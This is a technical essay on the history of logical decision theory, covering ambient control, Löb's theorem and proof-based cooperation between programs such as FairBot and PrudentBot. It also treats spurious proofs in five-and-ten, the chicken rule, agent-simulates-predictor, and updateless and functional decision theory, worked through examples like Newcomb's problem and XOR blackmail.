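Even if anything can be defined, a person who wants to control the physical world in this way needs a correct definition of it. If her axioms describe some other world, she will work out how to improve that world, and her conclusions may be useless in her own. Nesov's method also does not handle partial or uncertain definitions, which are the only kind anyone has of the physical world.

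A LessWrong contributor was alarmed by how far the idea seemed to reach. Chaitin's constant is the probability that a randomly generated program will stop, and its digits encode which programs stop. Some of those programs contain the agent, so the agent's decision helps to determine the digits. A hypothetical device with access to the constant could determine whether any ordinary program stops. A more powerful device could do the same for programs that use the first device, and so on up an endless hierarchy. The contributor thought the agent might control facts at every level and suspected that something must be wrong. Paul Christiano, another contributor, saw no problem with it, and the first contributor said that this mostly resolved his confusion.

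That seems right, because the agent's influence on the constant is the same influence it has on the program that stops only if it returns 1. Listing more such facts doesn't give the agent any more power. Nesov commented in that thread that, in practice, an agent can control something much more intelligent than itself only if it can predict how its possible actions would affect that thing, and it probably won't be able to unless the more intelligent party lets it.

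### Being a function of the agent

Commenters repeatedly objected that Nesov had described something real but should not have called it control. One critic gave the example of whether the number of eyes he has open is odd or even. This parity is a function of what he does, but he would not say that he controls it, because it is an abstraction. He would, however, happily say that he controlled a light that came on whenever the number was odd.

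Another reader answered that the parity is no more abstract than the fact that his eyes are open, and that whether a light "is on" is fairly abstract too. Nesov replied more generally that the notion of control in decision theory serves to present the consequences of an agent's possible decisions so that its preference can evaluate them, and that anything serving this purpose is control. So if an agent can value mathematical abstractions, its notion of control has to cover them.

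The critic accepted that people may use words as they please, but worried that so much seemed to depend on the wording. "I control something as real as this laptop" sounds like a reason to act, but "Some nonexistent abstraction happens to be a function of me" does not, since there are infinitely many such functions. He expected that once decision theorists gave up the idea of a real world, they would end up with many rival theories, and tiny differences in framing would lead people to act in completely different ways. He also dreaded adding the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics.

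Nesov found that prospect "scary" as well. He had hoped to limit preferences to the behaviour of programs, as Dai had done in updateless decision theory, but came to think he could not assume this limit in advance. He admitted that the current version of his theory had known philosophical and mathematical bugs. But he held that people already care a tiny amount about how things go in Tolkien's Middle-earth, even though it does not exist.

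The two sides are closer than they seem, because Nesov's definition covers what an agent can affect, while what it should care about depends on its preference. If someone's preference is entirely about the physical world, U is defined by physical facts, and whether she has an odd or even number of eyes open matters only if that is wired to a light. The critic's infinitely many abstract functions are reasons only for an agent that values them, and Nesov gives no argument that people value them to any important degree.

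Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, also defines control from the agent's point of view, but using probabilities rather than proofs. His slogan is that an agent takes herself to control a partition (a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true) if her probabilities for the alternatives track how desirable she finds them. On a simple reading, someone can control even something abstract, such as the parity of the number of her open eyes, if wanting it to be odd makes her more confident that it will be.

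### Breakfast and the log of all programs

A related dispute concerned universes causally disconnected from ours. One participant argued that if every mathematically possible universe exists, people in different universes cannot threaten each other. Someone who simulates another universe and interferes with it has only switched to simulating a different one, and the universe without the interference exists anyway.

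Nesov replied with a "universal log program", which runs every possible program on every input and writes each step on an endless tape. The program is short, and its output is fixed because it takes no input. The tape includes a record of the computation by which a certain mathematician chooses breakfast, so in Nesov's sense the mathematician's choice controls part of the tape.

Another reader agreed that the two are logically connected but questioned who was controlling what. If "you" are the abstract computation that chooses breakfast, then you do control the tape, but you also inhabit it, just as you inhabit the physical world. If "you" are a particular physical person, it is misleading to say that you control the tape, because the abstract computation controls both you and the tape. He could not see how, on either reading, you would threaten a parallel world or receive an answer from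 one.

Nesov accepted the first reading, but added that the log program does not have you as an explicit part and that finding your place in it takes a lot of inference. He argued that causal control is an instance of the same principle. The description of your own world mentions you explicitly, unlike that of a causally separate world, but the dependence is of the same kind. He also suggested that two worlds could come to depend on each other if agents in both analysed the log program and acted on their conclusions. An agent in either world often could not rule out that the other's decisions affected those conclusions.

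This shows at most that such dependence is possible. To make a threat, an agent would have to work out what a particular agent elsewhere will conclude and how that conclusion depends on the first agent's choice. The log program contains the answer, along with the history of every other computation, but Nesov gives no method for finding it. An agent that cannot rule out a link also has only a weak reason to act on it, since it usually cannot rule out a link that works in the opposite direction either.

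### Acausal control as a special case

Nesov also used "acausal control" more narrowly than most people in these discussions, to mean controlling one possible world from another. He treated it as one form of ambient control, which he also called logical control. Ambient control includes deciding how one's own possible world turns out and, more generally, settling any concept.

On this usage, an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem exercises ambient control, because the prediction and the choice belong to the same world. An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging exercises acausal control as well. Her choice to pay in the world where Omega asks for the $100 affects whether she gets the $10,000 in the world where the coin landed the other way.

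Nesov drew the distinction in reply to someone who planned to write about applying updateless decision theory to daily life. This person suggested that if a bully attacks you, you should do as much damage as possible and ignore any harm to yourself, because it is good for bullies to predict that you would. Nesov pointed out that such a threat works within a single possible world, so it is not acausal control in his sense. The other person admitted that he could never remember the new terms and used "acausal" for any winning behaviour that causal decision theory does not seem to recommend. Nesov conceded that his usage was mostly an attempt to standardise the vocabulary.

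Nine years later, Dai objected to the advice itself. A bully cannot read your source code and is bad at simulating you, so whether you actually fight back makes very little difference to what he predicted. The consequences of fighting, such as being arrested or sued, are serious.

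## What proof search finds and where it fails (2010–2023)

In Nesov's examples, the agent either had the theorem that two programs return the same output or could easily prove it. Whether such a proof exists is less clear when the programs look nothing alike and each one's output depends on what it can prove about the other. Slepnev used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 to show that one sometimes does. But the same theorem can yield a valid proof that leads an agent to a bad choice.

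### A program that proves its own output

Let □P stand for "the theory has a proof of P". Löb's theorem applies to any formal theory S that includes Peano arithmetic:

If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if S can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this statement only if it can already prove P. Gödel's result about consistency is the special case where P is a contradiction. In that case, □P → P means that S never proves a contradiction, and S can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

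*AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev 2010) uses the theorem to solve two puzzles. The first concerns a program that has access to its own source code and checks all proofs up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The program returns 1, although both outputs look possible at first. Let P be "the program returns 1". Leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, the argument goes as follows.

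1. The code shows that if the search finds a proof of P, the program returns 1. The theory therefore proves □P → P.
2. By the same trick that lets a program contain its own text, we can write a statement L that means "if L is provable, then P".
3. Suppose L has a proof. The theory can then prove L, and by checking that proof it can also prove that L is provable. Together these give it a proof of P. The theory can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
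4. Combining this with line 1, it proves □L → P.
5. That is exactly what L means, so the theory has proved L.
6. Since it has proved L, it can prove □L, and line 4 then gives it P.

Lines 2 to 6 prove Löb's theorem itself. Slepnev's full version, which he posted on the forum's wiki under his user name, Cousin it, also sets length limits for the proofs so that they fit within the program's own limit. He guessed the program would need a proof of length about 10,000 and might have to check 2^10,000 candidates to find it. A reader doubted the result would ever matter in practice, and estimated that even a computer the size of the universe could only search up to a length of about 500.

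In the second puzzle, programs A and B play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Program A looks for a proof of the statement P, "A and B return the same value". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. B follows the same rule, but it may use different code, a different proof system and a different limit on proof length. If both programs find a proof of P, both cooperate, which makes P true. Both proof systems can verify this, so the argument above produces a proof of P, and the two programs cooperate.

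Against a program that always defects, A defects too. If A cooperated, it would have proved that it returns the same value as the defector, which would be false. One reader thought that A could use this same reasoning to prove that both programs defect, and then cooperate because their outputs are equal. Slepnev replied that the reasoning assumes A's proof checker is correct, which A cannot prove.

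### Cooperation between different programs

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a simpler program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Economists had already designed programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against everyone else, but two such programs would defect against each other if they differed only in how they numbered formulas. FairBot can cooperate with programs whose code is quite different from its own, because its rule depends on what the opponent does.

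Suppose two people write FairBots independently. Let C1 be "the first cooperates with the second" and C2 be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so Peano arithmetic proves □C2 → C1 and □C1 → C2.
2. A proof of "C1 and C2" also yields a proof of each part. By line 1, if "C1 and C2" is provable, it is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove line 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "C1 and C2".
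4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Slepnev was the first to prove this, in an unpublished draft. If Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal theories, as long as both theories can prove everything that a suitable common core can prove.

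However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second test, it uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom to prove that FairBot defects against the program that always defects. FairBot would cooperate with that program if Peano arithmetic proved the falsehood that the program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

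These programs achieve more than the agent in Nesov's world2(), because nobody gives FairBot or PrudentBot a theorem about the other, or marks where the other's code depends on its own choice. They also don't need to decide whether they are the same computation, as Drescher's question seemed to require. They are clearly different computations, since they treat an unconditional cooperator differently, but their choices against each other are still logically linked.

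However, FairBot follows its programmer's rule of cooperating whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, without comparing its options. Barasz and colleagues point out that mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation, and that the form of FairBot's rule determines which one occurs. If two programs each defected on finding a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect. The proof search therefore finds a real dependence between the programs, but whether this leads to a good outcome depends on the rule the programmer chose.

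### Payor's shorter proof

Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives a shorter way to prove that a group of such programs will cooperate. It relies on a lemma by James Payor:

If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

The proof uses two rules about provability. If S proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. And S can prove that if an implication and its premise are both provable, the conclusion is provable too.

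1. x → (□x → x), which is true in ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the two rules.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because S has proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't need a self-referential statement such as L. For a group of agents, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove that x is true if there is a proof of x acceptable to all of them. It follows that everyone cooperates. Critch estimates that the argument is about a third as long as one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

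The members' rule uses the material conditional □x → x, so a member would also cooperate if it could prove that x has no proof, because that would make □x false and the conditional trivially true. This is harmless, since a consistent theory of this kind can never prove that any statement has no proof.

Payor was dissatisfied with cooperation by Löb's theorem. He wanted an agent to see how its action would affect the other agent, recognise that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it for that reason. He offered several alternatives in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, but later added that they might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had thought.

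### Five-and-ten

An agent of the kind Payor wanted has to reason about actions it will not take, and Löb's theorem can then lead it to choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how proof search could lead an agent to take the $5.

For each action, the agent looks for a theorem of the form "if I take this action, my utility is u" and keeps the first one it finds. It then takes the action with the highest u. Suppose the agent knows its search order, and knows that if there is a proof that taking $10 yields 0, it will find that proof before any other value for the $10. Peano arithmetic can then prove the following.

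1. If the agent takes $5, its utility is 5. This follows from the code of the world, and the agent will find the proof.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes $5.
3. Then there is also a proof that it does not take $10.
4. It follows that "if the agent takes $10, its utility is 0" is provable, since a false premise implies anything.
5. Because of the search order, the agent finds this theorem before it finds that taking $10 yields 10.
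6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes $5.

Lines 2 to 6 show that if there is a proof that the agent takes $5, then it takes $5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the agent takes $5. The agent has relied on a *spurious proof*, a valid proof about the result of an action whose conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action. The reasoning has the same form as FairBot's, but here it leads to the worse choice.

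The argument depends on lines 1 and 5, which go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". An agent that doesn't know its search order could not take those steps. The steps also cannot hold for every search order, because the agent could then use the same argument to prove that it takes $10, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

Slepnev's original agent had some protection against spurious theorems because it collected every theorem up to a length limit instead of stopping at the first one for each action. The true theorem that taking $10 yields 10 would then outrank the spurious one. But this works only if the limit is high enough to include the true theorem, and the programmer can't tell from the world's code how high that is. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) calls the limit a "magic constant".

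The agent fails because it uses material implication to express dependence. Once it has taken $5, the material conditionals "taking $10 yields 0" and "taking $10 yields 10" are both true. Having to discover what depends on its choice was not the problem, because the real dependence was easy to discover from the world's code. Still, an agent with a payoff table would take $10, and one that never reasoned about its own code would not have run into the problem. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that works out what would happen if various other programs stood in its place. This agent gets the right answer here, but it can no longer use logic to recognise copies of itself, which was the reason for searching for proofs.

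### An agent misled by valid proofs

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory. Slepnev (2012) constructed an explicit example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. The agent gets a utility of 5 if it returns 1, and 10 otherwise. If the proof is valid and shows that some action leads to a particular utility and that any other action leads to no more than that, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem in its own way.

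Let X be the statement "if the agent returns 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not return 1, the utility is at most 5". A hostile program, Q, searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent.

1. Suppose X is provable. Q then finds a proof of X and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of X is true.
4. The second half is true as well, because the agent did return 1 and the premise is therefore false.
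5. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. Slepnev needed the separate program Q because a proof can't be long enough to contain statements about what the agent does when it receives that proof.

Dai had left the mathematical intuition module unspecified, and Slepnev's example shows that it isn't enough for the module to give only valid arguments, because these could lead an agent to take any action at all. This can happen even if the module isn't hostile. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that the action paying 10 is better has to go through the calculation, but the spurious proof for the other action can skip it. A module that starts with actions likely to have shorter proofs might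 find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason.

The problem again comes from material implication, since the second half of X is true only because the agent doesn't take the action it describes. The case also shows that an agent that relies on a module to find dependences needs some control over which valid proofs the module looks for, which it can't get by checking the proofs afterwards.

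### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's fix was to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. This became known as the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent's formal theory proves no falsehoods, the agent never applies the rule, so the rule does not make it behave erratically.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. The agent uses it only to ask whether its formal theory S has a proof of a given statement, however long the proof might be. The agent has three steps:

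1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if agent() returns a, world() returns u". If this fails for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

The world is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where 1 again means taking one box and 2 means taking both. Slepnev proves two lemmas to show that the agent takes one box.

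- **Lemma 1:** S proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. As with Slepnev's earlier agent, both follow from the world's code alone.
- **Lemma 2:** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved that taking one box yields $42. With Lemma 1, this would give two different results for the same action, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then take one box under step 1, and S would have proved a falsehood. If S proves no falsehoods, this cannot happen.

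The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. S cannot prove Lemma 2, because the argument depends on S proving no false statements.

The oracle makes the magic constant unnecessary, because it covers proofs of every length. It also allows a clean definition of the best action as the one that S proves to be best, if there is one. The comparison would be ruined if S could prove what the agent returns, as it can for an ordinary program. Here it can't, because the agent gets past step 1 only if the oracle answers that certain proofs do not exist. To confirm that answer, S would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

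However, no real computer can have a halting oracle, and assuming one ignores the problem of limited time, since a real agent has to act after finding only some of the proofs. Slepnev's agent also gives up if it cannot prove a result for every action. He thought it gave a good account of problems where such proofs are easy to find, but said he had no good account of the others, such as a prisoner's dilemma between different players.

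Even with the oracle, the agent still has to discover dependences. If someone scrambles the code of the world, the agent can still recognise the problem as long as S can prove that the scrambled program is equivalent to the original. One commenter noticed that an outsider could also block unwanted proofs by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But the outsider would first have to find every instance of the agent in the world, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve. The chicken rule avoids this by making the agent unpredictable to S wherever it appears.

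Slepnev also looked for a version without an oracle. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent first finds a theorem for each action and notes L, the length of the longest proof. It then searches proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, and if it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action. Suppose it had found a spurious proof that taking $10 yields 0. The second search would also cover the true proof that taking $10 yields 10. Together, the two proofs would show that the agent doesn't take $10, so it would take $10, contradicting what it had proved. If the theory is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof. The method would still fail if the spurious proof were exponentially shorter than the true one, though Slepnev had not found an example.

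Benson-Tilsen gives some reason to think the chicken rule is hard to avoid. He considers agents that have a halting oracle and check possible utilities for each action in a known order. For such an agent, the only order that guarantees the best result, whatever the actual payoffs, is to check the highest possible utility first for every action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action yields the highest utility, so it would take that action.

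Even so, he finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, and the rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

### When the repair gives the wrong answer

Fallenstein found a variant of five-and-ten in which the rule itself makes the agent choose badly. Her example uses *modal UDT*, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to each, and takes the first action for which it finds one. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that modal UDT has no separate chicken step, but the order of its search has a similar effect.

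An agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 0. Action 2 always yields 5. A program that always takes action 1 would get 10, because Peano arithmetic is sound and so cannot prove that the program doesn't take it. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2 and gets 5.

To see why, let K be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take action 1".

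1. Suppose K is provable. By the rules of the problem, it is then also provable that action 1 yields 0.
2. The agent can easily prove that action 2 yields 5, so it takes action 1 only if it first proves that action 1 yields 10 or 5.
3. If it did prove that, it would have two incompatible results for action 1, so Peano arithmetic would prove that the agent does not take action 1.
4. So if K is provable, K is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves K.

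The agent can therefore prove that action 1 yields 0, so it accepts 5. This can also be explained using *models*, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms of a theory hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model of Peano arithmetic, but there are stranger models in which the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" holds. The agent takes action 1 only in strange models, where it does so despite a supposed proof that it won't. It considers only those models when it works out what would happen if it took action 1.

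One could reply that the problem is unfair because the outcome depends on what is provable about the agent, not just on what the agent does. The proof also applies only to agents that reason in Peano arithmetic, although Fallenstein says one could define a similar problem for a stronger theory. The failure is worrying because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. It proves exactly one outcome for each action, and the decision theory seemed to guarantee a good choice in that situation.

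Material implication causes the trouble here by letting the agent reason from its action back to a strange reason for taking it. This differs from the usual kind of spurious proof because, although the premise "the agent takes action 1" is false, the agent never proves that it is false. Writing the dependence into the problem would help only if whoever wrote the problem had already decided that supposing action 1 should leave arithmetic unchanged, which is the judgement that material implication gets wrong.

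### Judging by the length of the proof

Intuitively, true dependences should have shorter proofs than spurious ones. Proving that taking $10 yields 10 requires reading only a line of the world's code, whereas the spurious proof has to go through the agent's whole decision. In the discussion of the halting-oracle agent, a commenter suggested dismissing "if P then Q" when the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by altering the formal system to lengthen certain proofs.

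Scott Garrabrant later made an informal conjecture along these lines. Roughly, if "if P then Q" has a short proof, and "if P then not Q" has only a much longer proof or none at all, then Q is what would really be the case if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world and an agent for which this fails:

```
world():
    if agent() == 1:
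        return 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, otherwise 0
    return 5

agent():
    if Peano arithmetic proves "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should be worth 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it is worth 0:

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent, because of how the world pays out.
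2. Since the agent took action 1, its search succeeded, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can check that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1. It therefore proves that the agent gets 10.
4. The agent gets 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. So Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

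So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Peano arithmetic cannot also prove that action 1 gives anything other than 0, because in some of its models Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so the agent's search succeeds and the agent gets 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. If Garrabrant's conjecture is right, the agent really would have got 0 by taking action 1, and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

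The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only proofs of length up to n. The misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 is still short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of n. There is also a proof that action 1 yields 10, because Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 2, and anything follows from the false premise that it takes action 1. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

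The post traces the error to line 2, which it calls "causally backwards". The proof assumes the action and infers that the search succeeded, although the search's success leads to the action. Pearl's method of intervention would block that step by cutting the causal link between the action and whatever produced it. A proof has no causal links to cut, and the post concludes that nobody has a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

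The error resembles the one in Drescher's example about the remote digit of pi, where an agent seemed to control arithmetic because it could infer something about arithmetic from its own action. The agent has correctly found the relevant line of the world's code. It goes wrong because material implication does not distinguish between the consequences of an act and what must have been true for the act to happen, however short the proof is.

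### When knowing more hurts

Another problem is "agent simulates predictor", which Drescher described informally and Slepnev formalised in 2011. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent but can still reason about the agent in general terms. The agent computes the prediction and so knows what is in the opaque box. It then seems to have nothing to lose by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating it in detail, and leaves the box empty.

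*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two versions of this situation. One party searches Peano arithmetic for proofs of any length, while the other searches the set theory ZFC for proofs up to length N. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods. In both versions, the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

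| | The predictor uses | The agent uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent trusts the predictor | Peano arithmetic, no length limit | ZFC, proofs up to length N | One box: $1,000,000 |
| The agent simulates the predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length N | Peano arithmetic, no length limit | Both boxes: $1,000 |

The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

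1. Its own search is limited, so Peano arithmetic can go through the whole run and prove which action it takes.
2. Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, as ZFC can show. So the predictor proves that the agent takes one box if and only if it does.
3. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000, and no action provably yields more.

In the other version, the predictor's proof search is the limited one, so the agent can go through the whole search and find out what is in the box.

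1. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
2. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It cannot prove a better result for either action, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, obtains the same failure with more powerful oracles.

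Whether the second agent makes a mistake is debatable. A commenter on the 2015 post pointed out that the agent's theory cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. The agent therefore has no proof that the prediction will be right, and one could argue that it should take both boxes. The commenter was still troubled that the agent proves that one box would yield nothing, but not that one box would yield $1,000,000. If the link between the act and the prediction were simply unclear, one would expect it to prove neither. Slepnev counted the problem among those that are slightly unfair, which seems reasonable, since the predictor responds to how the agent reaches its decision. Even so, it counts against proof search that the agent gets only $1,000 because it can calculate too much.

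Unlike the earlier failures, this one comes partly from implicit discovery itself. The agent looks for what depends on its choice among the things it hasn't worked out yet, so the more it can compute, the less it appears to control. If the problem had included an arrow from the decision to the prediction, the agent could have kept that arrow while it considered taking one box. Material implication also contributes, because knowing that the box is empty is enough to prove "if I take one box, I get nothing". The chicken rule does not help, since the agent has not proved that it won't take one box. To preserve the dependence, the agent would have to suppose that a calculation it has just completed had come out differently.

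## Logical counterfactuals and functional decision theory (2014–2024)

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if a computation had an output that it does not in fact have. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier, because if a bus had been late, arithmetic and most of history would have stayed the same. But no consistent world contains a program that returns something other than what its code makes it return. Anyone who imagines such a world needs a rule for which other facts to change, and material implication doesn't supply one.

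### Two partial versions of updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, looked for a procedure that would identify an agent's best policy, given a description of an environment and the agent inside it. They were thinking of AI systems whose source code other people can read. In one of their test cases, *retro blackmail*, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code and can use it to predict what the AI will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay.

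A CDT agent pays once the virus is out. It would also turn down an earlier chance to reprogram itself to refuse, because the researcher works from an old copy of the agent, which it can no longer affect. An agent that treated the copy's reasoning as its own would reprogram itself and never face the demand.

Soares and Fallenstein's graphical version of UDT extends Pearl's method. The agent is given a graph of both logical and causal connections, with a node for its own algorithm. It sets that node to each available policy in turn, updates everything downstream, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. If the graph has an arrow from the algorithm to the researcher's prediction, the agent refuses to pay.

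Nobody knew how to construct such a graph from a detailed description of the world in terms of molecules rather than algorithms. Whoever built it would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Finding exact copies would still not be enough. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who makes the same choice as she does 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

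Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate, but she can derive this from the graph only if it represents the opponent's action as the result of both her algorithm and a random event. Agents who have a rough model of her, or who happen to think as she does, are even harder to represent.

The version based on proofs is a short implementation of ambient control and needs no graph. It searches for proofs in the same order as modal UDT, from the best outcome to the worst, but returns a whole policy. In retro blackmail the outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the copy would refuse as well, but no such proof for paying. Finding the proof includes identifying the copy and working out what it does, so nobody has to mark the copy in advance.

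The procedure needs a halting oracle and, like Slepnev's agents, can't handle outcomes that are merely likely. Its predictive power can also be a handicap. In a game of Slepnev's, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets the amount they wrote if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A person who knows only that her opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

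The procedure can also misjudge other agents. Suppose a program always returns Low, when High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return Medium, so it also proves that if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore name Medium as the best policy. Benson-Tilsen showed that the procedure's search order prevents this mistake when it evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. Anyone who answers that rocks have no options must then say which programs do.

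In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein also present a graphical and a proof-based approach. Philosophers call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a counterpossible.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the graphical approach into *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results, and produces that output. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both systems' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it. The systems need no common cause. For example, two species that never met could each invent arithmetic and build calculators that give the same answers.

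Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since a different display would have led to a different note. Correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink had the scribe bought a green one. These examples seem to distinguish dependence from correlation correctly, but they rely on claims about what would have been different. The scribe also isn't computing the sum herself, so "computing the same function" seems too narrow to define subjunctive dependence.

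The formula for FDT is closest to the one for CDT:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities and G is the graph. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her model for what her decision procedure returns when given P, G and x. As in TDT, she intervenes on her computation's output rather than her physical act. Unlike a CDT agent, she does not condition on having seen x, and uses it only to select which variable to set.

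Drescher's transparent boxes show what this second change does. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were empty. An agent who sees the million sets her output for the input "full":

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She leaves the thousand on the table. A CDT agent conditions on the full box and takes both.

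Soares and Fallenstein's *evidential blackmail*, better known as XOR blackmail, separates FDT from EDT. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost her $150 million. A perfect predictor, who knows whether there is a scandal, writes to ask her for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: that there is a scandal, or that she would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal and refusing would be evidence that there is one, so EDT tells her to pay. The average losses, in millions, are:

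An agent who pays: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

An agent who refuses: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An FDT agent refuses, because her graph has no arrow from her decision to the scandal. The letter problem has the same form as Drescher's puzzle about the remote digit of pi. She gets the letter problem right only because whoever drew the graph left out that arrow.

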